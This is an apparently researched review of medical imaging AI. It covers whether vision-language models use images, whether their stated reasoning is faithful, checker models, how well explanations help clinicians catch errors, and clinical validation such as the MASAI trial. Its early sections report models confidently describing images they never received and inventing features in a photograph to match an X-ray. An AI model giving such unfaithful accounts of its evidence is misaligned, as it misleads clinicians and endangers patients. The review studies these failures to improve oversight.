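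For 40 other questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. If the model had ignored the images, it would mostly have repeated its old answers and scored much lower. It was therefore using the new images, but not reliably. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

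Models can also describe images they were not given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When Gemini 3 Pro had to make a diagnosis from a missing medical image, it tended to diagnose disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. A hospital could prevent this particular failure with software that confirms the model has received the image.

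Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same benchmark, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model had learned patterns in the questions and could not read a real patient's X-ray, even though its explanations looked as if it had read one.

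*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether challenging a leading model would expose answers given without a real image. The model answered 60 questions from the Italian state medical examination, with either the real image or a blank white one. When asked whether it was sure, it changed 63% of its answers with the real image and 52% with the blank one. When told that three specialists disagreed, it changed 94% and 98%. How firmly the model held its answer therefore did not reveal whether it had a real image. Its own comments were also a weak safeguard, because it noted that the image was blank in 35 of the 60 questions but confidently answered 29 of those anyway.

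Training can make a model's answers depend less on the image even as accuracy improves. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared versions of a small open model on 400 questions. Training that rewarded correct answers to questions about images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%. But when the researchers swapped in a different image, the trained version changed only 40% of its answers, compared with 48% for the original. Across the versions, 38% to 43% of responses described something in the image even though the answer stayed the same with another image. Some of those answers may still have depended on the image, since two images can have the same correct answer. For example, most X-rays show no pneumothorax, so the answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" should often stay "no" after a swap.

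### What the newest models do

Some of the newest models can use medical images. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two brain scans were properly aligned, which requires comparing the images. Guessing would score about 50%. Without any worked examples, GPT-6 Astra was right for 91% of pairs of MRI scans and 88% of pairs of MRI and PET scans, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 54% and 51%. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could locate the pancreas on a CT scan, but that specialist models were still better at recognising fine detail in pathology images.

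A model can use the images it is given and still describe one of them inaccurately. In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired each of 40 real chest X-rays with two AI-generated photographs of the same imaginary patient. One photograph showed a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggested, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox. The other showed something similar that was unrelated to the disease and usually harmless, such as acne. The table shows how often models reported seeing a significant abnormality in the second kind of photograph that was not there.

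| Model | Photograph alone | Photograph with the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% |

GPT-6 Astra correctly described a harmless birthmark when it received only the photograph, but called it a bruise when it also received an X-ray that suggested an injury. Claude Fable 5.1 reported no blisters in a photograph of acne, but when the same photograph came with an X-ray suggesting chickenpox pneumonia, it wrote that many of the spots had a blister at the centre.

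The models used both images, but the X-ray changed what they wrote about the photograph, so the two images falsely appeared to support the same diagnosis independently. When the photograph did show the disease, adding the X-ray helped, and GPT-6 Astra's rate of missed abnormalities fell from 10% to 2.5%. The increase for Gemini 4 Argon in the table could be due to chance, and another AI model did the scoring. A clinician could catch these errors by looking at the patient's skin, but only if they check the description as well as the diagnosis.

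### Editing the reasons

Changing the image shows whether a model's answer depends on the image, but not whether the written reasoning affected the answer. To test the effect of the reasoning, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and made the model continue from the edited text as if it had written it. If the reasoning affects the answer, the answer should change to fit the edit.

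Changing the meaning of the written reasoning changed the answer in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma, two open medical models. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning rarely changed the answer. Both models therefore used their stated reasons most of the time, but in a substantial minority of cases the answer stayed the same after the stated reason had changed. Edits to the side of the body named in the reasoning had the least effect.

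The experiment requires access to a model's internal text, which radiologists don't have with a commercial product. A change in the answer also doesn't show that the original reason was true. A model could describe a line along the chest wall that isn't in the image and conclude that there is a pneumothorax. Its answer would follow from its reasoning even though the patient's lung was normal.

### Linking sentences to places and earlier scans

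One proposed remedy is to link each sentence to a box on the image, as Microsoft's MAIRA-2 does when it drafts reports. The scoring method released with MAIRA-2 first checks whether the radiologist's report supports a sentence, then whether the box is in the right place (*Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*, 2025). In *S-Chain* (2025), Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues published 12,000 medical images in which experts had linked each step of reasoning to a region. Training on these images significantly improved how well models matched text to regions.

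Boxes around image regions help a radiologist check more quickly whether a finding is real, but they show less about how the model produced the sentence describing it. For example, *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) creates training data by instructing a language model to take existing reasoning, keep its wording and insert a box before each sentence that mentions a region. The result reads as if someone inspected the region and then described it, although the description was written first. A model trained on such examples may still learn to use the region.

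*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) presents a way to test whether an explanation points to an image region that affected the model's answer. It edits the region that experts marked for a finding and keeps only the cases in which the answer then changes, so researchers know that the region mattered. According to the paper, chest X-rays are the only type of medical image for which both expert markings and a suitable editing model are publicly available.

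Radiologists can also check what a draft report says about earlier scans. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes a system from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic that compares X-rays over time. Radiologists marked errors in both its reports and the original ones. If a draft says that a pneumothorax is smaller than on Monday, the radiologist can compare the two X-rays. But a model that also receives Monday's report could write "unchanged" without comparing the images. Developers could test for this by replacing Monday's X-ray while keeping Monday's report.

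### A second model as checker

Another remedy is to have a second model check the draft. *CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) used an image classifier to look for 14 labels, such as pneumothorax, and language models to remove statements that the classifier did not support. The method was tested on drafts by MedGemma-4B, a small open model, for 4,145 chest X-rays. The share of the drafts' labels that were correct rose from 19.2% to 46.8%.

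Much of this improvement came from correctly labelling normal X-rays as "no finding". Without that label, the published figures imply a rise from about 15% to 22%. They also imply the following counts for pneumothorax, which was present in 101 of the X-rays:

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly reported | 32 | 15 |
| Wrongly reported | About 344 | About 28 |

The checker removed more than nine in ten false reports of pneumothorax, but also more than half of the true ones. A radiologist who received only the corrected draft would not know that the original had mentioned those true findings. Marking doubtful sentences and leaving them in would be safer. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a small checker that could support this by scoring individual sentences, and reports that it also works on drafts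 from models it was not trained on.

Some checkers compare an AI statement with the radiologist's report and a cited reference text, without examining the image. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) studied such checkers in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*. Checkers trained without statements that contradicted the report passed the usual tests, yet accepted 83% of contradictory statements on average. Adding contradictory examples and more varied reference text to the training reduced this to 24%. Even a good checker of this kind cannot verify a first draft, because the radiologist has not yet written the report.

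A model that checks another model's reasoning is also less useful if both make the same mistakes. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real cases, nearly all with images, that experts had chosen because they expected AI to fail. All seven failed on 11 of them. In nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. These results show that a model from another company may not provide an independent opinion, though they can't be used to estimate how often AI fails in routine work.

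The draft can also influence the checker. According to research cited by Bhowal and colleagues, medical vision-language models often follow text over the image. Developers could reduce this influence by having the checker record its own findings before it receives the draft. That would not help with the hip X-ray, because the second fracture would be missing from both the draft and the checker's findings.

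## Do explanations help clinicians notice AI errors?

If automatic checks and second models miss an error, a clinician is usually the last person who can catch it. An explanation helps only if clinicians reject more wrong outputs with it than without it. Four experiments on medical images allow that comparison, and none shows a clear benefit.

In the largest study, 457 American hospital clinicians used a model that researchers had deliberately biased, with or without image-based explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) asked 113 radiologists, some with heatmaps and some without, to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's diagnoses alone with diagnoses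 accompanied by step-by-step reasons. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gave half of 56 medical students and doctors an "evidence card", which named the part of the X-ray to look at and the signs to look for.

| Experiment and explanation | Measure when the AI was wrong or biased | Without explanation | With explanation |
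|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, image-based explanation | Diagnostic accuracy | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Senoner and colleagues, heatmap | Wrong outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasons | Wrong diagnoses not followed | 69.4% | 69.6% |
| Han and colleagues, evidence card | Wrong advice rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The difference for the hospital clinicians is not statistically significant, and the difference for step-by-step reasons is practically zero. Senoner and colleagues do not report a statistical test of the difference they found, and Han and colleagues do not treat theirs as evidence of better performance.

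Average accuracy doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians notice AI errors, because AI is usually right and an explanation may just persuade people to agree with it more often. Suppose software gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor agrees with it 80% of the time whether or not it is right. The doctor gets 74 cases right, 72 by agreeing with the software and 2 by overruling it. If a persuasive explanation raises agreement to 90%, the doctor gets 82 right, 81 by agreeing and 1 by overruling. Accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but the doctor catches one of the software's ten errors instead of two.

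### How strongly wrong outputs sway clinicians

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of over-reliance from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

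Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed the same 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both with and without it. With so few readers, this difference could be due to chance. Experience may also have helped more here because an expert can inspect the marked artery and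 recognise a harmless variation in its shape, whereas the boundary between two BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement.

### Heatmaps

The trial with the biased model tested systematic errors, which Amann and colleagues expected explanations to help with most. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

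Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered more than half of the loss. Even at the top of that range, the biased model would still have lowered accuracy by about four points.

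Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. They were not radiologists, who might have been quicker to recognize that an explanation was odd.

In Senoner and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw heatmaps had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's score. The difference was 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, but the published figures imply that the heatmap group raised fewer false alarms, with a specificity of about 77% compared with about 68%.

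Judging by these figures, the software was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays. Radiologists with heatmaps agreed with it on 82.1% of those 45, compared with 72.4% for radiologists without heatmaps, a difference of about four correct answers each on average. On the five X-rays where the software was wrong, radiologists with heatmaps overruled it slightly less often than those without. Five images are too few to show that heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching errors, but the gain in accuracy did not come from catching more of them.

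The same researchers also ran the experiment with 48 Siemens factory workers who were looking for faults in circuit boards. Heatmaps did help these workers catch the software's errors. They overruled 96.9% of wrong outputs with heatmaps and 86.4% without them, a statistically significant difference. The heatmaps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, and workers who knew the product could see whether a component was missing. A radiologist has no faultless version of the patient's lungs to compare against, and an ordinary blood vessel can look like a small lesion.

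*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of the more rigorous studies, an experiment by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap did not significantly improve it further (88.5%), and 31% of the changes they made because of the explanations were wrong.

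The review also cites an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce their reliance on wrong AI suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left the experiment out of their main synthesis because its explanations were designed by hand.

### Boxes, examples and named features

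An AI tool can explain its advice by marking where to look with a heatmap or box, or by showing a typical example of the suspected disease. A 2022 study compared boxes and examples among 220 American physicians, most of them still in training and about three in five of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious tool called ChestAId. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the relevant area, and the others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the tool had suggested.

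| | Physicians' accuracy with boxes | Physicians' accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference with wrong advice is not significant. More importantly, every group that received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes or examples were better than no explanation. The physicians looked at each X-ray before they saw the advice but did not record an initial diagnosis, so it is also unclear how many gave up a correct one.

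However, wrong advice strongly influenced physicians' diagnoses. For the two patients (of eight) with a pneumothorax, 95% of physicians made the right diagnosis when the advice was correct, compared with 23% when the advice was pneumonia.

Physicians who were shown boxes spent less time considering the advice and moved towards it faster, even when it was wrong. They did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful than the examples, so they may not have noticed this effect.

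Ud Din and colleagues consider examples more promising than heatmaps because examples make clinicians compare alternatives. Their strongest evidence is an experiment by Mertes and colleagues (2022), which compared altered images with two kinds of heatmap in 118 people. Participants understood the altered images better and trusted them more. But the participants were not medical experts, and the review reports no effect on their diagnoses.

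Only two studies in the review, both by Cabitza and colleagues, reported that explanations made decisions safer. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust better match the system's reliability. ChestAId's examples may have offered so little protection because they illustrated only the diagnosis that the tool had suggested. Seeing a typical pneumonia beside the patient's X-ray gives a clinician no particular reason to consider a pneumothorax.

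There is less evidence on explanations that name clinical features. Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations for fetal ultrasound with 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who found them useful in about three quarters of cases. Hamm and colleagues (2023) found that seven radiologists scored prostate MRI scans more accurately with explanations of this type. In a study of a similar task by Gulum and colleagues (2024), ten radiologists saw no clinical use in heatmaps. None of these studies assessed safety, according to the review's classification.

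### Written reasons and citations

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether written explanations make AI errors easier to catch. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from the NEJM Image Challenge, each with a CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw output in one of three formats from GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
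|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses with short justifications | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons for one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong. Spitzer and colleagues say step-by-step reasons worked because they helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct. Their figures support this when the reasons are compared with the list, but not when they are compared with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasons as with only the diagnosis.

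The group that saw step-by-step reasons also received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave these reasons and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One extra correct case in 20 could raise a radiologist's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, so better advice could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups.

The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step group still did better. They also compared the formats using only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists' accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. This second comparison is more direct, although it uses fewer cases and leaves out those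 where AI support made the most difference.

Spitzer and colleagues suspect the list misled radiologists because five named options look complete, so they stop thinking of others. Jin and colleagues propose showing a second answer, which might avoid this problem because the radiologist could compare the two heatmaps.

Citations can also make an answer look well founded. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, giving text-only questions to 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them, and judged whether each passage supported that answer. They could then change their own answer.

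Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. On average, apparent support was a useful sign that CORA was right. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians saw support in at least one citation, and on 65.8% of the others.

In 48 cases, however, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the passages seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, so the wrong answers with apparent support may also have been the most tempting even without the citations.

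These physicians had recorded their own judgement first, as Hatherley and colleagues recommend, and still gave up 15 of those 23 correct answers.

### Looking at the image again

An explanation could also help by prompting clinicians to look at the image again. Han and colleagues tracked participants' eye movements as they decided whether X-rays showed a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Six of the 24 AI recommendations were wrong. For these six, participants with evidence cards looked back and forth between the recommendation and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for participants without the cards. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3.

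The extra looking led to few additional corrections. Participants with cards rejected wrong advice in about 95 of 168 cases, compared with 86 for those without cards. Because the question had only two possible answers, someone who ignored the AI and guessed would have rejected about 84. The researchers took the correct answers from a public dataset's labels without making their own diagnoses, so some of the "wrong" advice may have been right.

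The evidence card was closer to instructions for a plausibility check than to most explanations, which are presented as showing what the model used. A heatmap may not prompt the same behaviour. In another eye-tracking study (Nagendran and colleagues, 2024, cited by Ud Din and colleagues), physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### Liking an explanation and deciding better

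Clinicians often like explanations that make little difference to their decisions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten British radiologists to judge how far lung cancer had spread. Each radiologist recorded a stage, then saw a simulated AI recommendation and finally an explanation. The explanations were heatmaps, plots of what the AI had supposedly learned, and decision trees. All three types made the radiologists significantly more willing to adopt the system, but in about 30 readings, only one staging decision changed after an explanation.

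When an explanation exposed a flaw in the AI, the radiologists also often mistook the flaw for a poor explanation. For example, one type of plot showed that the AI relied on an oversimplified rule about distance from the main tumour, and most of the radiologists ranked the plots last. A satisfaction survey would therefore give a low score to an explanation that had revealed a real problem.

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) also found a change in trust without a significant change in decisions. Twenty Dutch radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT scans, and half of them were shown descriptions of each nodule's size, density, edges and location, presented as the reasons for the AI's classification. Trust fell significantly in that group, but the number of assessments that radiologists changed did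 not differ significantly between the groups. Two radiologists, not the model, had provided the descriptions, which did not always fit the model's estimate of cancer risk. Ewals and colleagues think this mismatch may have reduced trust.

Ud Din and colleagues' review shows how much conclusions about explanations depend on what researchers measure. The table covers studies that measured each outcome directly.

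| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' view of clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety, including resistance to wrong outputs | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Higher trust counts as a positive result in this research, although it is harmful when the AI's output is wrong. In a study by Bergomi and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions, including deliberately wrong ones, across all forms of explanation. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer tool, and the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell.

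The positive counts also call for some caution because 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated most of the 51 as having a high risk of bias. Two thirds of the studies of diagnostic decisions had positive results, but some compared AI plus an explanation with no AI, so the AI's answer rather than the explanation may have produced the improvement.

### Why the results conflict

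Some of the disagreement comes from differences in expertise. In the ChestAId experiment, when the advice was correct, boxes worked better than examples for non-radiologists only if the tool reported high confidence, and for radiologists only if it reported low confidence. Non-radiologists may follow a confident tool too readily, while radiologists may need a visible reason before they accept low-confidence advice. If so, the same explanation could make a non-radiologist over-rely on the AI and stop a radiologist from dismissing good advice.

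Error rates also varied. The software was wrong on about 10% of the X-rays in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, 25% in the ChestAId experiment and 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study. Researchers need enough errors to measure how people respond, but frequent errors may make participants more wary. Long runs of correct outputs in a clinic could make clinicians less wary.

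Whether heatmaps raise average accuracy also depends on how often the software is wrong. If radiologists responded to heatmaps as they did in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy would rise unless the software was wrong in more than about 58% of cases, even though radiologists would catch fewer of its errors.

Some errors are easier to catch than others. When ChestAId suggested congestion of the lung's veins in a patient with pneumonia, 53% of physicians still made the right diagnosis. When it suggested a lung nodule in a patient with a broken rib, 14% did. That X-ray was difficult, though, and only 54% got it right with correct advice.

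Whether explanations help also depends on how much time clinicians have. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study spent about 10 seconds on each X-ray. Those in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had no upper time limit, so they could read step-by-step reasons that averaged 189 words. A radiologist with a long worklist might skip explanations that long.

Few results come from working hospitals, and they conflict. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study by Carlile and colleagues (2020) in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps for COVID-19 pneumonia during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. By contrast, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a significant improvement at three centres when clinicians used AI with explanations to grade narrowing of the neck arteries on ultrasound.

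The use of simulated advice may matter more than any of this, because an explanation can help clinicians notice an error only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. In the ChestAId experiment, radiologists drew more precise boxes for advice with higher reported confidence, but the researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so the precision of a box gave physicians no information about whether the advice was right. Explanations from real software may be more informative, although most of Jin and colleagues' brain tumour heatmaps were not.

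Nearly all of these experiments also lasted a single session. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time, so it is unclear whether radiologists who use the same tool for a year learn which heatmaps to distrust or stop looking at the heatmaps altogether.

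## Can explanation replace clinical validation, or validation replace explanation?

Short experiments with chosen cases cannot show how often a product is wrong in a working hospital or what happens to patients as a result. That requires *clinical validation*, which uses patient data, reader studies or trials to gather evidence that a device performs as claimed in its intended use. Explanations cannot supply an error rate, because a detector that is wrong half the time could still produce a perfectly faithful heatmap with every output. It is less clear whether good validation makes explanations unnecessary.

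### From a test set to routine use

Validation can go through five stages, and each one leaves something for the next to answer.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Developers run the model on images they held back from the hospitals that supplied the training data | Whether it works on new patients from those hospitals | Whether it relies on a shortcut found there |
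| External test | Researchers run it on images from other hospitals | Whether accuracy holds with other patients and scanners | How clinicians respond to it |
| Reader study | Clinicians interpret cases with and without the tool | Whether they are more accurate with it | Behaviour under a real workload, and effects on patients |
| Prospective trial | Clinicians use it on patients as they arrive, ideally with random assignment | Effects on care and outcomes | Rare failures, other settings and later versions |
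| Monitoring in use | Hospitals track outputs, disagreements and outcomes | Drops in performance, and some rare failures | Errors that nobody discovers |

Few tools in published research reach the later stages of validation. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* (Haj Qasem, Al Sariera and colleagues, 2026) found that most studies relied on a single dataset or institution and that prospective evaluation in a real clinical workflow was very rare.

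Hospitals can also do some validation themselves. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024), guidance for British hospitals, describes running software in *shadow mode*, in which it processes images but clinicians do not see the results. This lets a hospital count the cancers that the software flagged but its radiologists missed, without risk to patients. But shadow mode cannot show whether the radiologists would have believed the software.

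The guidance also describes comparing a department's results before and after it introduces AI. This is cheaper than a randomised trial, but other things, such as staffing or which patients doctors refer, may change at the same time.

### What the MASAI trial tested

Breast screening has some of the strongest evidence for imaging AI. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, a commercial product called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

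*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers screening detected in each group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening round.

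| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI, a ratio of 1.20, so the result just meets their standard for being no worse. It doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

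The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI detected 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers to find, so many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. The trial covered only one round, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Encouragingly, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and these were mainly small cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

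In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that radiologists saw the software's risk score for every examination. For examinations scored 8 to 10, about 30% of the total, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, each with its own score, but only after a first reading without the marks. The marks and their scores showed where the software suspected cancer and how strongly, but not why.

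The software also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In effect, the radiologists checked the plausibility of the output by looking at the mammogram.

The trial therefore tested a combination that included the scores, the marks, the smaller number of readers and the instruction about recalls. The comparison group had none of these, so the results do not show how much the marks contributed. Measuring that would require another group of women whose radiologists saw the scores but not the marks. The results also might not hold if the maker added a heatmap, because radiologists who saw it might recall different women.

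MASAI shows that an imaging tool can do well in a large trial without giving reasons for its outputs. It is less certain whether the result would hold elsewhere. The trial used one brand of mammography machine and one reading centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal's news site, notes that results could differ with less experienced radiologists. A larger British trial may help settle this. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part over three years. The trial will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist when AI assists.

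### Failures that validation can miss

Software that makes no serious errors in a test may still make many in use. Suppose it makes none in 300 randomly chosen cases. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the test therefore cannot rule out an error rate of about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that used the software on 50,000 scans a year would have about 500 serious errors a year.

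If a test of n cases finds no failures, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that result is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. Showing that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 300 cases has only a 26% chance of including any failures.

The problem is worse for subgroups. If 30 of the 300 patients have had lung surgery, a perfect result for those 30 is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% among such patients. MASAI was a very large trial, but its researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the software worked equally well for women of different ethnic backgrounds.

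Some patients are missing from the tests altogether. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), more recent guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, cites a study in which it was unclear for 41% of devices whether they were suitable for children. It also mentions a warning from American radiologists about a tool that missed bleeding in a child's brain.

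The rule of three also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones, but a new scanner or a software update can suddenly change the images. The college's guidance describes a breast screening site where the AI tool's recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography system, so that it flagged nearly half of all examinations. The update had altered the contrast and processing of the images, while the AI had stayed the same. Choosing a new threshold for the updated system solved the problem.

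In the guidance's other example, the AI itself changed. A hospital ran two versions of a tool for measuring lung nodules on the same CT scans, and they gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

Trials are also slow. The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. Those results are for Transpara version 1.7.0. The college warned in its 2024 guidance that newer software may have replaced the version tested by the time a trial's results come out.

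### Do explanations fill these gaps?

Explanations can sometimes point to a failure before it happens. Suppose a pneumothorax detector is right in all 300 test cases, and every patient with a pneumothorax also has a chest drain. The test results do not reveal a problem. But if the heatmaps repeatedly highlight the drains, a developer has reason to expect that the detector will miss cases in patients without drains and raise false alarms in patients whose lungs have healed but who still have a drain.

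The developer would still need X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax but no drain to find out whether the detector fails on them and how often. If it missed 30 of 100 such cases, a hospital could use that miss rate, but not the heatmaps, to judge how dangerous the shortcut was. The heatmaps would have helped the developer choose which patients to test, which is valuable when a random sample might contain only a handful of them.

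Reassuring explanations are weaker evidence. Even if none of the 300 heatmaps highlights a drain, the detector may still use a shortcut that heatmaps fail to expose, such as image sharpness. A sensible heatmap for today's patient also doesn't show that the software was trained on enough similar patients to be reliable.

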